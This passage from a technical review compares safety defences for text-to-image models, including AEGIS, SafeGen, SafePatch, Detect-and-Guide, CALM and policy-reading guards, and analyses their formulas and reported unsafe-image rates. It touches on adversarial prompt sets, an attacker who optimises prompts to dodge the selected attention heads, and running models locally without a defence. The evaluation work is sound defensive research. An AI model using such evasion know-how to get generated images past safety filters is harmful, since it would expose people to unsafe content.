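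If the anchor direction is $(1,0)$ and a head contributes $(0.6,0.8)$ under the violence settings, the similarity is 0.6, so the gate is fully open and the result is $(0.6-4.5,\;0.8)=(-3.9,0.8)$. The contribution is now about four times its original length and points almost directly away from the anchor. A simple projection, the kind of edit that SAFREE applies to token embeddings, would give $(0,0.8)$, as would AEGIS's formula with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$. Huang and colleagues found that the defence removed too little when they raised $\beta$ towards 1.

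A similarity of 0.002, with a contribution of about $(0.002,1)$, gives a gate of $0.002/0.01=0.2$ and a push of $4.5\times0.2=0.9$, so the result is about $(-0.9,1)$. This correction moves the contribution by 90% of its length, although Huang and colleagues describe corrections in this range as subtle. The gate is already fully open at a similarity of 0.01, where the two vectors are 89.4 degrees apart. In a space of 400 dimensions, about 42% of randomly chosen directions would exceed that similarity, so in practice the gate is almost a switch that turns on whenever the similarity is positive.

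AEGIS nevertheless did little damage to everyday pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score fell from 30.85 to 30.21 with the nudity defence and to 30.66 with the violence defence, while FID either worsened slightly or improved. The choice of heads probably explains this. At the top head for violence, harmless prompts had consistently low similarities, so the gate may stay mostly shut for them.

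This explanation fits an experiment in which Huang and colleagues applied the same push to randomly selected heads. FID rose to 260.1 for nudity and 548.7 for violence, which means that the pictures had collapsed. Many heads may respond in much the same way to any prompt, including the anchor, which would keep the gate open all the time. The experiment shows that the selection protects picture quality, but not that only the selected heads can suppress the concept, because the unsafe-image rate also fell to almost zero with random heads. A weaker push on random heads, adjusted until FID was normal, would have been a fairer test.

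### AEGIS on older models and on FLUX.1

| Unsafe-image rate | Visual synonyms, no defence | Visual synonyms, AEGIS | I2P, no defence | I2P, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, violence | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, nudity | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, violence | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
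| FLUX.1, nudity | 85.39% | 39.70% | 37.00% | 13.43% |
| FLUX.1, violence | 57.85% | 26.28% | 13.46% | 7.74% |

The results on the two older models are very good. The rate of 0.03 is 3 pictures out of 89. The rate of 0.00 for violence is none out of 121, so the true rate could still be as high as 3%. On version 1.4, AEGIS also lowered the rate on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts to 0.09 for nudity and 0.03 for violence.

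AEGIS's lead over the best existing methods is smaller than it appears from the rates. In pictures generated from visual synonyms, NudeNet detected 116 breasts, buttocks and genitals without a defence, 4 with AEGIS, 4 with ConceptPrune and 5 with Receler. Nearly all of the difference between the rates for AEGIS and ConceptPrune comes from detections of armpits, bellies and feet.

On FLUX.1, AEGIS removed only a little over half of the unsafe pictures from visual synonyms, even though Huang and colleagues had searched that model for new heads. It still did better than the four defences they compared it with. They publish one set of strengths and don't say whether they adjusted it for FLUX.1, so better tuning might help. The architecture could also be the reason, since joint attention lets the text representation change in every block and CLIP gives the prompt a second route into the model.

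Some of the FLUX.1 figures also don't fit the paper's prompt counts. Neither 39.70% nor 26.28% corresponds to a whole number of pictures for the prompt sets described. Averaging over several runs could explain this, but the paper mentions no repeats. The undefended rate on Ring-A-Bell is 86.32% for both nudity and violence. That rate matches 82 of the 95 nudity prompts, but no whole number of the 235 violence prompts gives it, so the reported fall to 12.34% for violence has no reliable starting point.

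Huang and colleagues also simulated an opponent who knows the selected heads and optimises prompts to avoid activating them. The similarity to the anchor fell, but the unsafe-image rate stayed near zero, which they take as a sign that the heads are hard to avoid. However, the optimised prompts had moved far from their original meaning and might have produced harmless pictures without any defence. Huang and colleagues don't report what these prompts produce on an undefended model.

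On five hard negatives (harmless lookalikes) per concept, AEGIS had CLIP scores of 35.32 for nudity and 34.77 for violence, against 33.12 and 33.26 for the undefended model. The scores would have been identical if the gate had stayed shut and the random starts were the same, so AEGIS probably did change these pictures, in a way that happened to match the prompts better.

AEGIS added less than a second to the time taken to generate a picture (3.99 seconds instead of 3.11). It doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the defence out, as with Safe Latent Diffusion.

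For each concept, the builder has to supply a written anchor and 120 labelled prompts, and the search for heads has to be repeated for each model. AEGIS thus changes where the concept is matched, but the concept must still be specified in advance. The results on version 1.4 are good evidence that the defence generalises to new wordings of a concept, since heads chosen with visual synonyms also worked for I2P and adversarial prompts on the same two concepts. The paper does not test whether a violence anchor protects against self-harm or horror, and nothing in the method suggests that it would. A builder could write an anchor for drunk driving or any other unsafe combination, but would have to think of it first.

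### Learning from pictures instead of words

SafeGen uses almost no text to specify unsafe concepts. It learns from pairs of sexually explicit and censored pictures, so the wording of a prompt should hardly matter.

The evidence for this is good but not uniform. Besides doing well on visual synonyms, SafeGen lowered the unsafe-image rate from 73% to 4% on MMA, a collection of adversarial prompts, and from 94% to 23% on Ring-A-Bell. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that it removed 91.3% of the nudity when tested on short, neutral prompts about people from 50 countries, similar to those Schramowski and colleagues used. On a different set of adversarial prompts, however, they measured an unsafe rate of 57% with SafeGen and 55% without it.

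Detector errors may partly explain that last result. Meng and colleagues used NudeNet together with Q16, a classifier for many kinds of harm that is known to flag borderline pictures. When they inspected their own method's pictures by hand, they judged none unsafe, although the detectors had flagged 9%. They don't report a similar inspection for SafeGen, whose censored pictures might also trigger false alarms.

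SafeGen wasn't trained to block violence, and its effect on violent pictures is unclear. Meng and colleagues found that the share of unsafe pictures in I2P's violence category fell from 32% to 13% with SafeGen. On Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, it fell only from 96% to 91%. The I2P categories overlap, so the detectors may have flagged some pictures from its "violence" prompts for nudity.

Meng and colleagues' own defence, SafePatch, leaves the original model unchanged and adds a second network beside it. At every step, the system adds the two outputs:

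$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)+S_\phi(z_t,t,c,s)$$

$S_\phi$ is the safety module, which starts as a copy of the U-Net's encoder, and $s$ is a written instruction such as "Add clothes to the person". The connections from the module are initialised to zero, so the module has no effect at the start of training.

The training data consist of unsafe prompts and safe pictures. A language model rewrites each unsafe prompt with as few changes as possible, and the image model generates candidates from the rewritten version. Safety detectors, a vision-language model and human reviewers then discard candidates that are unsafe or have lost other parts of the scene. During training, Meng and colleagues add noise $\epsilon$ to the safe picture but give the model the unsafe prompt, and they minimise

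$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_u)-S_\phi(z_t,t,c_u,s)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $c_u$ is the unsafe prompt. If the true noise is 0.3 and the original model predicts 0.5, the module learns to output −0.2. Ordinary pictures with matching captions teach it to output almost nothing when no correction is necessary.

Since the module receives the latent, it could learn to correct what is forming in the picture. On the neutral country prompts, SafePatch removed 93.1% of the nudity, the best rate in the comparison. But ESD removed 91.7%, and its builders had trained it with a written anchor and no pictures. These prompts are a real case of harmless wording that leads to unsafe pictures, and here learning from pictures made almost no difference. (The result also supports the suspicion that ESD's poor performance in the AEGIS comparison was peculiar to that set-up.)

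SafePatch's advantage is clearer when the test covers several kinds of harm. On all of I2P, it cut the share of unsafe pictures from 27% to 7%, compared with 11% for SafeGen and 12% for Safe Latent Diffusion. For violence, the share fell from 32% to 8%. On everyday captions, SafePatch had a CLIP score of 31.46 and an FID of 24.90, both slightly better than the undefended model's 31.28 and 25.22. On Ring-A-Bell, it lowered the share of unsafe pictures to 6% for nudity but only to 24% for violence.

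Meng and colleagues trained a new module for SD-XL that lowered the rate on I2P from 12.35% to 0.82%. They report a similar fall for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 14.82% to 1.54%, although the undefended version 2.1 has a rate of 24% in their main comparison. The two tests must have used different prompts or counting methods.

SafePatch requires its builder to specify far more than AEGIS does. The builder has to choose the categories, collect unsafe prompts for them and approve thousands of safe pictures. Meng and colleagues trained SafePatch on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs. More pairs gave better protection, which suggests that coverage depends on the examples.

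The instruction $s$ may be a weak point. A language model writes it, and the paper doesn't explain how the system chooses an instruction for a new prompt. If each concept has one fixed instruction, the user's wording may hardly matter. But if the language model derives the instruction from the prompt, it is unlikely to mention blood when somebody asks for red paint, and the defence would again depend on the prompt's wording.

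### Finding the unsafe part of the picture

SafePatch also tries to direct its corrections to the relevant parts of a picture. It uses cross-attention between its written instruction and the latent, but its training pictures have no labels marking those parts. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own attention to locate nudity, then corrects only that area.

Cross-attention normally scores image regions against the tokens of the user's prompt, but a builder can also compute scores for other tokens. Li and colleagues take the regions' queries during generation and compare them with keys for the phrase "nude person", which produces a map of where the picture currently resembles that phrase. The user's prompt affects the map only through the picture, so this method comes closer than AEGIS to looking for the concept in the picture.

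The phrase worked badly at first. In one example, the map spread into the background and marked a cat, presumably because a cat wears no clothes. Li and colleagues therefore kept the model fixed and trained the phrase's embeddings on eight generated pictures, five unsafe and three safe. A segmentation program made masks of the exposed skin in the unsafe pictures, and the safe pictures had empty masks. Training made the map match these masks more closely at every noise level. After training, the map marked nudity in new scenes and styles, including paintings and sculptures, and no longer marked the cat.

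The correction is a form of safety guidance, like Safe Latent Diffusion's, with a strength that varies across the picture:

$$\text{strength}=5\cdot f\cdot T(a)$$

Here $a$ is the map's value at a position, between 0 and 1, and $f$ is the share of the picture where the value is at least 0.5. $T(a)$ rises from 1 at $a=0.01$ to 5 at $a=1$, and positions below 0.01 stay unchanged. If $f$ is 20%, the strength is between 1 and 5. If $f$ is only 2%, the strength is between 0.1 and 0.5. If no part of the picture reaches 0.5, no correction is applied, which protects pictures without nudity. The correction is also weak for small figures.

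Li and colleagues generated four pictures for each of 931 sexual prompts from I2P. Detect-and-Guide cut NudeNet's detections of five exposed body parts from 1,070 to 86, a 92% reduction. MACE cut them to 56 and AdvUnlearn to 10, but both followed everyday prompts less well. When a multimodal model rated how well pictures fit their prompts, Detect-and-Guide scored 0.72, the original model 0.70, MACE 0.59 and AdvUnlearn 0.54.

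Of the 86 remaining detections, 32 are male chests, which are not very serious. Without them, the reduction is about 94%. The defence was less effective on adversarial prompts, where detections fell by 88% on Ring-A-Bell and 78% on MMA.

Li and colleagues traced some failures to pictures the model had memorised from its training data. In those cases the picture settled within the first five steps, before guidance could do much. Guidance might have more time to act on visual synonyms, whose pictures turn unsafe fairly late according to Huang and colleagues, but Li and colleagues didn't test them.

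Detect-and-Guide requires its builder to supply a phrase, eight pictures and a mask for each unsafe picture. That is little specification for a defence that handles new poses, styles and wordings. However, all the evidence concerns nudity, which occupies a definite part of a picture. Blood does too, but the safe examples would have to include ketchup and red paint for the map to distinguish them from blood. Horror often comes from the mood of a whole scene, so a mask for it might cover the whole picture.

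### Correcting only the prompts that need it

A defence can also protect harmless pictures by leaving most prompts alone. Park and colleagues measured how much broad text-based defences disturb harmless terms, and built CALM to avoid that disturbance. CALM uses their 30 unsafe terms for each of I2P's seven categories and matches each term with a harmless counterpart that a language model wrote. For example, it pairs "corpse" with "mannequin" and "stabbing" with "pinpointing".

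CALM first checks whether the prompt leans towards the unsafe side of these pairs. For a prompt embedding $x$, an unsafe term $u_i$ and its counterpart $b_i$, the margin is

$$m_i=\cos(x,u_i)-\cos(x,b_i)$$

It combines the 30 margins of a category into one score:

$$s_c=\gamma\log\Big(\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i}e^{m_i/\gamma}\Big),\qquad\gamma=0.1$$

CALM uses only categories with a positive score, and at most three of them. If there are none, it leaves the generation unchanged.

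Park and colleagues call the score a smooth maximum, but one matching term may not be enough to make it positive. If one margin is 0.12 and the other 29 are −0.05, the score is about −0.04, so CALM does nothing. With the others unchanged, the single margin would have to exceed 0.25 for the score to be positive.

For an active category, CALM averages the differences between its unsafe and harmless terms to get a direction $q$ of length 1. It then edits each token embedding $h$ that lies too far along that direction. With one active category, the edit is

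$$h^{*}=h-\max\big(0,\;q^{\top}h+0.05\,\lVert h\rVert\big)\,q$$

If $h$ has length 1 and $q^{\top}h=0.20$, CALM subtracts $0.25q$, which lowers $q^{\top}h$ to −0.05, just on the harmless side. A token at −0.10 is already past that point, so CALM leaves it unchanged.

CALM's second correction acts on the picture as it forms. During the first 30% of the steps, CALM compares the noise predictions for the unsafe terms with those for their harmless counterparts. The difference gives a direction in the latent, and CALM reduces the part of the guidance that points that way. The correction could in principle respond to blood that the prompt doesn't mention. But it runs only if the prompt's embedding has activated a category, so CALM never applies it to "spilled red paint" if that phrase falls on the harmless side of the pairs.

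Most of its effect also seems to come from the text correction. In a test with 30 prompts, the unsafe-image rate was 0.067 with both corrections, 0.100 without the picture correction and 0.289 without the text correction. The difference between 0.067 and 0.100 is one prompt, so the picture correction may add very little.

In tests of nudity, CALM did well on prompts that carry an unsafe meaning in their embeddings. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Park and colleagues found that it cut the rate from 0.797 to 0.076 on Ring-A-Bell and from 0.962 to 0.182 on MMA, while the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 0.312 to 0.309. As with AEGIS, the result was worse on FLUX.1, where the Ring-A-Bell rate fell from 0.734 to 0.430.

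Park and colleagues provide better evidence than most that a defence can work on content outside its list. In a small test, the unsafe-image rate hardly changed when they used only a quarter of the pairs, and lists from two other language models gave similar results overall. They also tested CALM on ViSU, which covers 20 categories of harm, and had a vision-language model judge 200 pictures per method. CALM reduced the unsafe share from 32% to 11.5%, while Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to 18% and SAFREE to 20.5%. The 20 categories probably overlap a good deal with CALM's seven, so this is stronger evidence about new wordings and subtypes than about new kinds of harm.

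Some of the pairs are debatable. Under self-harm, "depression" and "hopelessness" count as unsafe and are paired with "low mood" and "uncertainty". A user who wants a poster about depression may get a milder picture than they asked for. Park and colleagues show some borderline prompts for which CALM preserved the picture well, but they don't report how often it does so.

*SAGE* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to Yousaf and colleagues' method of the same name, is also meant to reach beyond a fixed word. During training, it repeatedly searches for related embeddings that still produce the concept and erases those too. The search starts from the concept word and explores the region of text around it, and a description of paint may lie well outside that region.

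### Guards that read a written policy

If a defence uses a multimodal model that answers questions about a picture, its builder can change the concept it looks for by editing a written policy, without collecting pictures or searching for attention heads. OpenAI's reasoning model for checking ChatGPT's images and Lv and colleagues' MiShield-8B are of this general kind, though both also needed training.

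Park and colleagues used such a policy to evaluate CALM. For each of I2P's seven categories, they wrote a question about whether the picture shows, suggests or implies that kind of harm. The question about violence lists fighting, threatening weapons, physical restraint and blood from violence, among other things. The model Qwen3-VL answered 0 for no meaningful evidence, 1 for weak or ambiguous evidence and 2 for clear evidence. Park and colleagues counted both 1 and 2 as harmful.

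That last decision affects pictures of red paint, which may well get a 1 because they could show blood. Counting 1s as well as 2s would catch many visual synonyms but probably also flag plenty of innocent pictures. Counting only 2s would miss more of the synonyms and flag fewer innocent pictures. The rule for ambiguous pictures is therefore part of the specification, even though it doesn't name any concept.

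The result also depends on the model that interprets the policy, so two services with the same rules could block different pictures. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, CALM had the lowest average rate of unsafe pictures on I2P, 0.159 compared with 0.378 for the undefended model. When Park and colleagues used Gemma 3 instead, CALM was only about level with a version of Safe Latent Diffusion that has an added correction step.

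A written policy can generalise further beyond its examples than an anchor can, because the model reading it uses general knowledge of what objects and scenes mean. MiShield's success on categories left out of its training supports this, since no detector of blood or bare skin could recognise a harmful meaning that several harmless pictures convey together. But the policy still has to cover the harm in some form.

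These guards normally check the finished picture, so they can withhold it but not repair it. A developer could run one earlier, because the denoiser's prediction at every step gives an estimate of the finished latent. Correction would then start only if the guard flagged an estimate. But early estimates are blurry, and each check would require decoding a picture and running a model with billions of parameters. AEGIS, by contrast, adds less than a second per picture in total.
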